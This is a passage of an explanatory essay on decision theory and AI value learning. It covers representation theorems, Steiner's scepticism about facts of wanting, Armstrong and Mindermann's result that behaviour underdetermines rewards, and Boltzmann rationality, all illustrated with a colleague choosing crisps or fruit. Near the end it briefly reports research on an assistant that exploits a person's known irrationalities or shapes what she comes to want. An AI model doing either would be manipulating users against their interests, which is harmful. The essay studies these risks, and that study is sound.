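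Roussos describes a way to keep transitivity while allowing such gaps. The colleague needn't make the missing comparison, but it must be possible to fill in all her gaps coherently. Suppose she also thinks a late train more likely than her manager being away, and her manager being away more likely than the café having coffee. Any three of these four claims include two she hasn't compared, so she could always say that she merely has a gap. But her four judgements form a circle, so she will violate transitivity however she fills the gaps, and on this view she is already at fault.

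The model's numbers then represent a completed version of her opinions. If she has made only the first two comparisons, we could give coffee, rain and a late train probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, or equally well 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1. Roussos says we can rely on the order, which comes from the colleague's own judgements, but shouldn't rely too closely on the exact values. Advice sometimes depends on those values. With our earlier utilities, she ought to stay at her desk if the probability of coffee is below 0.4, so she should go under the first set of numbers and stay under the second. Unless she makes further comparisons, we can't use the model to advise her.

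### Are these exact requirements?

We could instead read a formal theory as a list of exact requirements. Rosanna Keefe reads her own theory of vague language this way. She stands by everything it implies, and a counterexample would refute it.

Bayesianism does badly by this standard. It requires people to be certain of every logical and mathematical truth, so the colleague would be irrational if she were unsure whether 1,457 is prime (it is not, since it equals 31 × 47). Mathematicians would also have been irrational to be unsure about Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. Roussos finds these judgments plainly wrong and concludes that if Bayesianism is a theory, it is a bad one.

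A defender could restrict the theory to people who have complete and precise beliefs, but Roussos replies that it would then be about people who are nothing like us. The defender might also leave the problem of mathematical certainty to other researchers. Roussos thinks modellers do this anyway, and that someone still has to say which results we can trust in the meantime.

The choice between models and exact requirements may be less stark than he suggests. The rule that the colleague must be able to fill her gaps coherently itself looks like an exact requirement. It doesn't assume that she has an opinion about everything, and a convincing counterexample would refute it. So modelling can help philosophers find the kind of requirements Keefe wants. Roussos leaves open whether we will end up with one true theory of rational belief or a collection of models.

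### What a representation theorem proves

Many decision theorists have looked for a firmer foundation in representation theorems. These start from axioms about preferences, such as transitivity and completeness. Another common axiom, independence, requires roughly that if two options have the same outcome in some circumstances, that outcome shouldn't affect which option a person prefers. The popular answers to Allais's choices violate it.

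A representation theorem shows that if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility, using some probability function for her beliefs and some utility function for her desires. In Savage's 1954 version, only one probability function fits her preferences, and the utilities are fixed once we choose a zero point and a unit.

A simplified example shows how preferences can determine these numbers. Suppose we offer the colleague lottery tickets for a cup of coffee, and she knows the chance of winning with each. We give a coffee a utility of 10, and a losing ticket or a wasted walk a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a morning at her desk and a ticket with a 40% chance, the morning has a utility of 4. If she is indifferent between walking to the café and a ticket with an 80% chance, her probability that the café has coffee is 0.8.

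In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley (2004) complains that decision theorists have rarely distinguished between measuring people's degrees of belief and justifying claims about which ones are rational. Bradley reads Ramsey's theorem as a solution to the measurement problem. But our method with the tickets measures the colleague's beliefs correctly only if she combines them with her desires as expected utility theory says, and the theorem doesn't prove that she does.

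### Different beliefs, same preferences

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that unless we simply assume expected utility theory, the same preferences are compatible with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. In his example, we replace each probability p with

c = 9p + 1

The colleague's degree of belief that the café has coffee is then 9 × 0.8 + 1 = 8.2, and her degree of belief that it has run out is 9 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.8. These are not probabilities. They add up to 11, although a certainty has a value of only 10. But we can also change the decision rule. To value an action, we now multiply each outcome's utility by the new degree of belief, subtract the utility once, and add up the results:

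V(A) = Σ [c(S) × u(A, S) − u(A, S)]

V(go) = (8.2 × 10 − 10) + (2.8 × 0 − 0) = 72  
V(stay) = (8.2 × 4 − 4) + (2.8 × 4 − 4) = 36

The values were 8 and 4 under the old rule. The new values are always nine times the old ones, so the two rules give the same result for every choice she could face.

A function like 9p + 1, where p is a probability function, might describe a different state of mind from p, or the same one in unusual notation. Alan Hájek has given what he calls a "flat-footed" reply, that such a function isn't a probability function on the standard definition. A draft paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, objects that nobody's beliefs are literally functions. Functions represent beliefs, and more than one function may represent the same beliefs accurately.

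The draft compares beliefs to lengths. If we measured rods by multiplying their length in metres by nine and adding one, rods of 2 and 3 metres would measure 19 and 28. Laid end to end, they would measure 46, one less than the sum of 19 and 28. We would need a new rule for adding lengths, but the rods would be the same. Zynda's example seems to be like this, because the new decision rule only undoes the change to the numbers.

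The draft also describes a case that we can't dismiss as notation. Suppose the colleague thinks the café is just as likely to have run out as to have coffee. But every outcome matters 1.6 times as much to her if it has coffee, and only 0.4 times as much if it has run out:

EU(go) = 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0 = 8  
EU(stay) = 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 4

The values are the same as before, and she would again make all the same choices. This is an odd way to value a morning at one's desk, but people do value things differently as circumstances change, as when money matters less to someone seriously ill. If we asked this colleague how likely the café was to have coffee, she would say 50%, whereas the original colleague would say 80%. A strict behaviourist would see no difference between them. The draft, which takes degrees of belief to be real, concludes that having certain beliefs must involve more than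 having preferences that fit them.

### Can the theorem tell us what someone believes?

In *Rejecting Representationalism*, the preprint of a 2011 paper, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue that a theorem that uses people's preferences to represent them as having certain beliefs and desires doesn't show that they actually have them. Representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller doesn't make it one. If Sherlock Holmes took on all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but somehow kept his own preferences, the theorem would represent him exactly as before, because his preferences hadn't changed.

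We need a further assumption to infer someone's actual beliefs from a representation, such as that people really do satisfy the axioms and that the theorem's numbers describe them. Many experiments suggest that people don't satisfy the axioms, and so does everyday behaviour. For example, many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could explain this by supposing that they get a special satisfaction from bargains on groceries, but saying that people maximise utility tells us very little if we count every habit and impulse as part of it.

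We could assume only that the numbers are roughly right. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, including cumulative prospect theory, predict preferences better. The rough version still gets some things right, such as that people tend to bet more on what they think is more likely, but we already knew those things from folk psychology. Or we could say that the numbers would describe people if their preferences did satisfy the axioms. But nobody has studied such people, and they might form their preferences in many different ways.

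Finally, we could define a person's degrees of belief as whatever numbers the representation theorem assigns to her. Most people would then have none, because their preferences violate the axioms. Those who did have them would maximise expected utility by definition, so nobody would need the advice to maximise it.

Bradley's reading of Ramsey suggests a partial answer. A thermometer also relies on an assumption, that its liquid expands steadily as it warms, and we trust it because physicists have checked this in other ways. If psychologists found that the colleague combined beliefs and desires in roughly the right way when making simple bets, we could use those bets to measure her beliefs. But psychologists would then also need to be able to study her beliefs without the bets. Meacham and Weisberg recommend a similar approach, in which we treat degrees of belief as an idea inherited from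 folk psychology and leave the details to empirical research.

Zynda suggests treating as real, at most, what all the rival representations have in common. Philosophers usually take this to be only an order, which shows that the colleague thinks some things more likely than others but not how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of the difference matters. We hardly need to think before betting on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but we would hesitate between betting on Bush being an alien and on Dick Cheney being one. The obvious explanation is that our confidence differs much more between the first two claims than between the second two.

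### From a representation to advice

Decision theorists have also used representation theorems to argue that people ought to maximise expected utility:

1. People's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms.
2. If they do, we can represent those people as maximising expected utility.
3. So people ought to maximise expected utility.

Meacham and Weisberg point out that the first two steps show at most that people ought to be representable as maximisers. Suppose Jones wants above all to drink the glass of whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. His choices may match those of a puritan who maximises expected utility perfectly. He would then meet this weaker requirement, even though he has defeated his own purpose.

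David Christensen tries to close this gap with another norm. If someone is more confident of one thing than of another, she ought to prefer a prize that depends on the first to the same prize depending on the second. He hopes to show that only people whose degrees of belief are probabilities can satisfy both this norm and the axioms. But the norm restricts only the ranking of someone's degrees of belief. Suppose the colleague's degree of belief is 0.9 that the café has coffee and 0.2 that it has run out, which add up to more than 1. She can still satisfy the norm by preferring to bet on coffee. If she cautiously treats her 0.9 as 0.8, she will make the same choices as someone with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

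We could draw the weaker conclusion that people ought to choose as if they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think the representation theorem is then irrelevant, because this conclusion only repeats the demand that people's preferences satisfy the axioms.

Okasha prefers a mentalist reading for describing people but thinks normative decision theory needs a behaviourist one. On a mentalist reading, utility measures how strongly the colleague wants things, so we have to explain why she should be indifferent between a certain 4 and a 40% chance of 10, when a cautious person might prefer the certainty. One clear advantage of a behaviourist reading is that utilities only represent her preferences, so they already reflect her caution and we only have to defend the axioms.

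But this reading also limits the advice we can give. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out the argument that if preferences are whatever choices reveal, the theory can only require people to be consistent, which gives them too little guidance in new situations. Consistency may give a little more guidance than that. If the colleague is indifferent between her desk and a 40% chance of coffee, consistency requires her to prefer a 60% chance to her desk, even if nobody has offered her one before. But she could also regain consistency by changing her mind about the 40% chance. The theory doesn't specify which preference she should give up, and it gives no grounds for criticising Jones.

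Okasha's division therefore seems too neat, at least for everyday advice. A friend who tells Jones to drink the whisky is relying on what Jones wants, not only on what he chooses. The other half of the division is also disputed, since Thoma defends a behavioural reading of preferences even for explanation.

### What could show a normative model to be wrong?

Albert (2018), in *Critical Rationalism and Decision Theory*, argues that normative decision theory is supposed to tell people how to decide in their own interest, so it is false if following it doesn't serve their interest. Albert thinks this is a problem for Bayesianism. This test is hard to apply to a single decision because a sensible gamble can lose. We would have to look at how someone fared over many decisions and agree on what counted as doing well.

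Roussos tests normative models against our considered judgements about what is rational. Those judgements conflict over Allais's choices. Savage changed his answer on reflection, but other people think the popular answers are reasonable and reject the independence axiom. If they still think so after someone has explained how those answers conflict with the axiom, their answers are hard to attribute to carelessness and are evidence against the axiom.

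Lukas Beck and Marcel Jahn propose that a normative model succeeds if it fits judgements that we have independent reason to accept. On their account, even a machine-learning system that nobody understands could succeed. Roussos objects that they give no reason to expect such a system to be right about new cases, and that it wouldn't explain why anything was right or wrong. Realists make a similar complaint about as-if models of choice, except that a descriptive model would have to capture causes, while a normative one has to capture reasons.

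A normative conclusion can also depend on a false assumption that nobody regards as a norm. In 1983 William Gehrlein used simulations to show that majority voting becomes more likely to produce circular preferences as the number of voters grows. This made democracy look irrational, though in practice such circles are fairly rare. Gehrlein had assumed that voters were equally likely to have any ranking of the options. Christian List later proved that if voters' preferences depart even slightly from this assumption in certain systematic ways, the chance of a circle falls towards zero as the number of voters grows.

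Roussos adds that a counterexample counts directly against a model only if it falls within the model's scope. For example, a model of uncertainty about coffee and rain needn't cover how confident people should be about an unproved theorem. This is reasonable, but modellers could also use it as an excuse to dismiss counterexamples, so they should state the scope before anyone finds one.

### Must advice start from human limits?

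The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contrasts two ways of falling short of the ideal. One is failing to buy soap when you could easily do so and it would be better by your own standards, which the book counts as a mistake. The other is forgetting past dinners. An ideal Bayesian would remember every dinner she has ever had, but hardly anyone would call it irrational to forget, and telling people to remember them all would be useless advice.

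Advice has to account for some of these limits that a standard for judging decisions can ignore. Suppose the colleague could find an option worth 10 by a careful calculation, but she makes an error three times in ten and then gets nothing. A simple rule of thumb always gets her an option worth 8. The calculation is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7 to her on average, so we should recommend the rule. To compare the two methods by expected utility, we needed to know how often she makes errors.

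Some philosophers build such limits into the model. Roussos notes that these models are more complicated, but that users can take their results more literally.

An adviser may also need to know what causes the errors. If the colleague keeps walking to the café when it is closed, an as-if model of her choices might predict this well without showing whether she is mistaken about the opening hours or goes out of habit. We should tell her the hours if she is mistaken, but if she goes out of habit she may already know them, and a note on the office door would probably help more.

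## Whether there is a fact about what a person wants

An adviser who isn't sure why the colleague keeps walking to a closed café can ask her. An AI system that acts on her wishes may have little evidence of them except what she does. Suppose an assistant orders the office snacks, and the colleague always chooses crisps over fruit. The assistant could order more crisps, or it could order only fruit on the grounds that she wants to eat better and keeps giving in.

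If there is a fact about which of these she wants, the designers can build an assistant that tries to discover it. The assistant may get it wrong, but better evidence should help. If there is no such fact, the designers have to choose a model of her, and they can't settle the choice by watching her for longer. They would need some other reason, such as that she would accept the model herself.

### The thermostat and the crisps

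Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems could learn human values, argues that there is no fact about what a person wants. He starts with a thermostat that turns on the furnace whenever its sensor reads below a set temperature. If we say that it wants the house to be at 20 degrees, we will usually predict its behaviour correctly. But if someone blocks the vents that lead upstairs, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them. It now behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be at 20 degrees.

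Steiner thinks it is a mistake to ask which of these the thermostat really wanted. We could say, for example, that in both houses it wants to send a signal when one voltage is lower than another, but then the word "wants" adds nothing and we might as well describe the physics.

Steiner thinks people are similar. In the environment in which humans evolved, a person would behave as if he wanted fresh fruit and vegetables. If we offer him crisps, he eats those instead. We can cover both cases by saying that he wants food that tastes good. If someone then injects him with heroin, he will behave as if he wanted more heroin, and we need anatomy and chemistry to predict that. Each time we widen the range of environments, we need a less idealised description. Steiner denies that any level of idealisation is the true one, and in a later essay, *The AI is the model*, he says the same about levels of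 abstraction.

A realist could reply that the person wanted tasty food all along, and that fruit was the tastiest thing he could get. On this view, "he wants fruit" was a mistake that the crisps exposed. But if we always prefer the description that covers more environments, we end up with chemistry, which doesn't mention wants. A realist who stops at "tasty food" needs a reason to stop there. The reason might be that heroin changes what the person wants, whereas crisps only give him a new way to get it. But the realist still has to explain the difference between changing a want and revealing one.

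The level at which we describe a want matters much more in new circumstances than in familiar ones. In the discussion of *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner gives the example of someone who wants to be healthy. We could say that this person wants health, or that they want to keep their organs as they are now, and with today's medicine both descriptions might lead to the same treatment. With better technology, someone who wanted health might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wanted to keep their organs would refuse.

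### What the objectors said

One commenter objected that anyone who builds an AI system wants something from it. If we say it would be bad to build an assistant that assumes people have wants, we have to explain what "bad" means, probably by mentioning what somebody wants.

Steiner replied that people do want things in the usual sense, because models that include wants are useful for predicting what people do. He denies only that a person's physical state picks out one privileged set of wants. In an imaginary dialogue he wrote, a critic suggests that Steiner's own way of modelling himself is privileged, since an AI could find and use it. Steiner answers that he uses several models of himself, all vague and fallible. He also thinks it doesn't help to say that he wanted whatever he ends up doing, because that gives him no guidance while he is still choosing.

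This seems a fair answer to the charge that he contradicts himself, but it commits him to more facts about what people want than his thermostat example suggests. If all three of the colleague's rough models of herself include wanting to avoid a heart attack, an assistant that ignores this has made a mistake by any standard she would recognise.

Another objection was that people can introspect and thermostats can't. The colleague may know that she wants to eat better, even if nobody could infer this from the crisps she eats. Steiner mostly agreed, but he said that introspection is better at producing talk than at producing a utility function over states of the universe. He added that dividing the mind into parts, one of which introspects, is another abstraction that could be done in different ways. That is true, but an assistant that orders snacks only needs to know about crisps and fruit,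 not a utility function over the universe. People's reports about themselves are more useful on such questions.

The commenters also said that some models of a person are better than others. For example, we can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random opponent at chess by assuming that he wants to win and is good at it, even if we can't predict a single move. A purely mechanical model would need far more computation to reach the same conclusion. Steiner suggested that a different psychological model might predict as well by splitting the role of "wants" among several parts that sometimes conflict. Such a model could predict what people say about their wants without containing anything that corresponds to a want.

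Elsewhere he distinguishes several purposes a model of a person can have, including predicting behaviour, choosing good actions and matching how we ordinarily talk. No model is best for all of them. He also accepts that a description in terms of chemistry will be a bad one if we are trying to extend our everyday talk of values. So once we know what the model is for, some of his levels are better than others. His remaining argument is that everyday talk is compatible with several levels, and that facts about the person's atoms don't determine which of them to use.

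### Five explanations of one choice

Steiner's argument is informal, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a related result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They ask what we could infer about a person's reward function if we already knew her whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. We could then predict her perfectly, and we would learn nothing more by observing her behaviour.

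To get from her policy to her reward function, we also need her planner, the rule that turns rewards into actions, with all its errors and biases. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, the two are compatible with her behaviour when

p(R) = π

One quantity is known and two are unknown, so many pairs will fit. The paper calls three of these pairs degenerate. The first three rows of this table apply them to the colleague's choice between crisps and fruit. The other two rows give a more plausible explanation, with invented numbers, and the same explanation with its signs reversed.

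| Explanation | Reward for crisps | Reward for fruit | How she chooses | Predicted choice | What would serve her best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Crisps | Crisps |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Crisps | Fruit |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes crisps whatever the rewards are | Crisps | Either |
| Tempted by salt | 0.2 | 0.8 | Adds 1 to anything salty, then takes the highest | Crisps | Fruit |
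| Tempted, with signs reversed | −0.2 | −0.8 | Reverses the signs, adds 1 to anything salty, then takes the highest | Crisps | Crisps |

All five explanations predict that she will take the crisps, but an assistant that maximised her reward would act differently depending on which one it accepted. It would order crisps if it assumed she was fully rational, and fruit if it assumed she was fully anti-rational. If it assumed she was indifferent, it would have no reason to order anything.

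The same constructions work for a person's whole life. In the fully rational explanation, we give a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Every missed train and mistyped password then counts as something she wanted. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* describes the three degenerate explanations in everyday words: people are always fully rational, always fully anti-rational, or don't prefer anything to anything.

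In fact, a policy doesn't rule out any reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the rewards and simply output the policy. So the colleague's behaviour is consistent with her wanting above all to stub her toe and being extremely bad at planning to do it.

This ignorance can lead an assistant to make bad decisions. A decision's regret is the most reward the person could have had minus the reward she got. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and others on corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever an assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret. With two snacks and rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2. An assistant that always orders crisps has a regret of 2 if crisps are worth −1 and fruit is worth 1. If it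 tosses a coin instead, its average reward in that case is 0, so its regret is 1, half of the worst possible.

Researchers who study reward inference already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine rewards. For example, we could give the colleague 3 extra points each time she enters the café and take them away when she leaves. If we ignore discounting, a round trip adds nothing to her total, so she would make the same choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that in a given environment, behaviour determines rewards only up to adjustments of this kind, however much data we have.

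This ambiguity is milder. It arises even when we know exactly how the person chooses, but the adjusted rewards recommend the same actions in the environment where we observe her. Researchers can reduce it by watching her in other environments. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) combines varied environments with the more modest goal of learning only the part of another player's rewards that matters strategically. Neither varying the environments nor narrowing the goal would help with the five explanations in the table. If we don't know the planner, we can construct rival explanations for every new environment too.

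### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

Scientists often face a similar problem, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points. They usually deal with it by preferring simpler hypotheses, a principle known as Occam's razor. We might hope that "she likes crisps" or "she finds salt hard to resist" is simpler than "she minimises her reward in everything she does".

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Suppose the shortest program for everything the colleague would do is a million bits long (all the figures here are invented). No compatible planner and reward function can be much shorter, because we could turn them into a program for her behaviour by adding a brief instruction to apply one to the other. But a degenerate explanation needn't be much longer than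 the million bits. A hundred more might be enough to define a reward of 1 for whatever the program outputs and 0 for anything else, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. So the degenerate explanations are among the simplest compatible ones.

Reversing the signs also takes only a few bits. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether the colleague is tempted by salt and would be better off with fruit, or has the opposite rewards and the opposite planner.

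The remaining step, that a sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. The argument for it is that such an explanation has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. For instance, it would have to account for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay, and for why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of this information isn't in her behaviour, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same actions. Some people have changed their minds about the rational answer to Allais's choices after hearing an argument.

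If all this takes 5,000 extra bits, the sensible explanation is 4,900 bits longer than the degenerate one. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so the sensible explanation would be 2^4,900 times less likely.

The conjecture could be false. Perhaps the shortest program for the colleague's behaviour contains something like her wants and biases, because that is how her brain produces the behaviour. A sensible explanation would then be about as short as the degenerate ones. Simplicity still wouldn't favour it over them, but the "fully rational" explanation would contain a copy of that program, including her wants and biases. We could also describe the whole history of the universe as a single law with no starting conditions, but few physicists would conclude from this that there is no fact about what the laws are.

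### How much depends on the language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the string "00" stands for the sensible explanation of the colleague and every rival takes millions of characters. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but we can choose languages that make the constant as large as we like.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations are short to write, including applying a planner to a reward function, reversing a sign and building a planner that ignores its input. Ordinary programming languages seem to meet this mild condition. The invented language does not, and its designer would have needed to know the sensible explanation already.

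Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, suggests that human brains are a little like such a language. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning, although a program for an angry god would be much longer than one for electromagnetism. Evolution has given us machinery for understanding other people, so explanations that use it feel simple to us, but they may not be simple for an AI system without it.

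Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. We could penalise explanations that take a long time to run, since the fully rational one seems to run the colleague's whole policy once for each available action. But the indifferent explanation runs it only once, and the paper sketches a way to speed up the others. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone wouldn't exclude the fully rational explanation, whose planner is trivial, and the indifferent explanation would sifmilarly survive a limit on the reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three degenerate explanations, but it would allow hybrids, such as that she is fully rational on some days and indifferent on the rest.

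### What a realist can still say

The theorem shows that behaviour underdetermines wants, even if we know everything a person does and prefer simple explanations. It doesn't show that there is no fact about what the colleague wants, just as Zynda's rescaled degrees of belief don't show that she has no beliefs. To conclude that there is no fact about what she wants, we would also have to assume that nothing except behaviour bears on it, and a realist has no reason to accept that.

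Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which looking inside someone would help. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, and two exactly opposite rewards could each have led her to do so. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

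Now suppose we can read the algorithm that Alice follows. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The first Alice is playing for money and the second for love. The authors warn that we can infer her motive this way only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. Brain states have no labels, so we would have to work out what they represent, which is a hard but ordinary task in neuroscience and psychology.

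Testimony is less straightforward because the colleague's policy covers what she would say as well as what she would eat, so "I wish I ate more fruit" is more behaviour to explain. On the anti-rational explanation, she says it because saying it gives her the lowest reward. To use her words as evidence, we have to assume that people can usually tell what they want and usually say so. This assumption doesn't follow from her behaviour, but it could be true, and psychologists can look for evidence about when introspection goes wrong.

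Armstrong goes further than the theorem and says that when we attribute preferences to a person, we are taking a stance towards her rather than stating a fact about the world. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but its purpose is to find out what to satisfy rather than to predict behaviour. He concludes that a superintelligent AI could know everything about human behaviour, decide that people are fully rational, and not be wrong.

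Veedrac, a commenter on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, disagreed, comparing preferences to temperature. We can use a temperature scale that rises or one that falls as things get hotter, and we can't choose between them on grounds of simplicity, but some things are still hotter than others. On this view, the reversed signs show only that the numbers in a reward function are arbitrary, and the colleague's liking for crisps is a real emotional state. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not describe us as having any specific preferences, and that it is enough for us to have them by our own judgement.

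The realist's argument is stronger for simple likes and pains. An observer who decided that people enjoy burning their hands would have to ignore what the burn does to their hands, attention, memory and mood. But suppose the colleague enjoys crisps and also wishes she didn't eat them. A complete account of her brain might include both the enjoyment and the wish, and still leave open which of them the assistant should serve.

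### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward inference needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation. People constantly judge what others want and when those people are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human judges too, they must share assumptions of this kind.

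The word "normative" covers two kinds of assumption here. The assumption that people can usually tell what they want is psychological and could turn out to be false. Evidence about the colleague's brain may support assumptions of this kind. The assumption that the assistant should give more weight to her considered wish than to her appetite is about how to treat her, so it needs a different defence.

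The most common assumption in reward inference is that people are noisily rational. They choose better options more often, and a number β says how much more often:

P(crisps) / P(fruit) = exp(β × [R(crisps) − R(fruit)])

Suppose the colleague now takes crisps 88 times in 100. The left side is then about 7.3, and its logarithm is about 2. If β is 2, crisps are worth 1 more to her than fruit, and if β is 1, they are worth 2 more. If β is −2, fruit is worth 1 more than crisps. Her choices fit all three equally well, and we exclude the last only by assuming that people tend to choose what they want.

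Several recent papers modify this assumption without abandoning it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns systems that learn a reward function from people's ratings of AI outputs. The method varies β where a language model detects signs of bias, instead of using one value throughout. This improved the learned rewards even when the detection was imperfect. But somebody has to decide what counts as a bias, and letting a language model overrule people's explicit feedback risks paternalism, as the paper notes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, so her early choices at a new snack bar needn't reflect settled tastes. It assumes less than noisy rationality does, but it still has to assume something about how she learns.

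Economists make similar assumptions when they estimate preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that economists and AI researchers handle the ambiguity differently because they have different goals. Economists sometimes treat the reward as known, for instance by assuming that a serving player values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0. They can then infer her beliefs from how she serves. The assumption is reasonable for a professional match but would be risky for a parent playing a small child.

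### Learning from cases with known answers

Another approach is to collect behaviour from people whose goals are already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept that behaviour alone is not enough to infer a person's goals. They train a system on pairs of behaviours and known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour without a model of how people choose. They prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, no method could do better on average. In simulated robot tasks, the system learned from very poor demonstrations, and in principle it could also learn from gestures.

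The method needs new behaviour to be of the same kind as the training behaviour, and it needs someone to supply the known rewards. Supplying them is easy if an experimenter has told people to move a block to a certain place. It is much harder for the colleague and her crisps, because whoever labels her behaviour has to decide whether she wanted them, which is the question we began with.

Clickbait poses the same problem on a large scale. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* defines it roughly as something people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. Programmers can train a system to recognise it from labelled examples, but they rely on their own sense of what readers want whenever they choose an example, correct an error or decide that the system is good enough. This usually works, because programmers and readers are human and make similar assumptions.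 The paper advises programmers to notice when they are relying on their own judgement, even when it feels like ordinary debugging.

### Looking for wants inside the head

Armstrong next looked for preferences somewhere other than behaviour. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces a research agenda that leaves most of the inference to the AI, once people have built in the right assumptions. The basic unit is a partial preference, which compares two situations in a person's mind that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The AI would collect many of these, partly by asking brief hypothetical questions, give each a weight and combine them into a utility function. Preferences about preferences, such as the colleague's wish not to want crisps, would change the weights of the others.

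Armstrong says that we choose to count these mental states as preferences, and that nothing compels us to. He seems too modest about some of them. If the colleague does picture herself eating fruit and think that would be better, this is a fact about her that an assistant could get wrong. The choice comes in when the AI weighs this thought against her enjoyment of crisps. Steiner doubts that the result could be a separate object we plug into an AI. In *The AI is the model*, he argues that a utility function covering whole histories of the world would be too large to build or use, so the AI would have to keep consulting its model of the person while it planned.

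Learning too much about how people go wrong may also be risky. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, model a recommendation system with varying amounts of information about its users. They conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. An assistant that knows the colleague can't resist salt could use this to sell her crisps without giving her anything she values.

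The 2024 essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* gives a more realist answer. It proposes that the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about the person's values. The values are real to the extent that we can summarise many of those signals as the output of one consistent valuation, just as we can summarise many books and films as being about the same boy. The signals might not fit any such summary, in which case the values would not be real in this sense. The essay also suggests how to distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If the colleague's brain starts to respond differently to salt as she gets older, her values may have changed. If it has responded the same way for years and she has only just noticed, she has learned something about her values.

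The theorem doesn't apply to this proposal, because the proposal looks for a simple summary of brain signals rather than of behaviour. But Steiner's argument still applies in part. One commenter mentioned rats that find salt unpleasant until they are short of it, and then rewarding. We could say that their values change, or that they value a stable balance of salt throughout. The essay's approach favours whichever summary is more compact, which at least gives us a way to choose a level. Drugs are a harder case. The essay treats a drug rush as a fault in the signal, like a television screen that has gone half blue, but another commenter pointed out that some drug users say they simply like drugs.

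### More than one want, or none yet

There may also be no single answer to what the colleague wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what human values mean, and that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, so that no common scale measures them. There may be a fact about how much the colleague enjoys crisps and another about how much she cares about her health, but no fact about which she wants more. An assistant that scored both on one scale would then be making up the comparison, even though everything it had learned about her was true.

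The fact may also not exist until someone asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction with AI systems helps create people's preferences as well as revealing them. If so, satisfying people's expressed preferences isn't enough, because a system could do this by shaping what they come to want. Suppose the assistant orders only crisps for a year, and by the end the colleague sincerely says that she prefers them. The assistant's model of her is now correct. To find out whether it was correct at the start, we would need to know what she would have said if the assistant had kept ordering both.

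## What happens when the assumed model of a person is wrong

To learn what the colleague wants from what she does, an assistant needs a rule that connects the two. Most researchers use the rule we met as noisy rationality, which they also call Boltzmann rationality. Under this rule, the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × value):

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b))

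The sum runs over all the options b, and when β is 0, people choose at random. The rule is easy to work with because it needs only one number to describe how often someone goes wrong. But it treats every mistake as random, and many aren't. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model and the person's actual behaviour.

Suppose β is 1 and the colleague values fruit one unit above crisps. Boltzmann rationality predicts that she will take fruit e / (e + 1), or about 73%, of the time. In fact she reaches for the crisps out of habit, and takes fruit only 27% of the time. The assistant works backwards from this figure:

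R(fruit) − R(crisps) = ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1

It gets the size of the difference right and the sign wrong, so it orders crisps.

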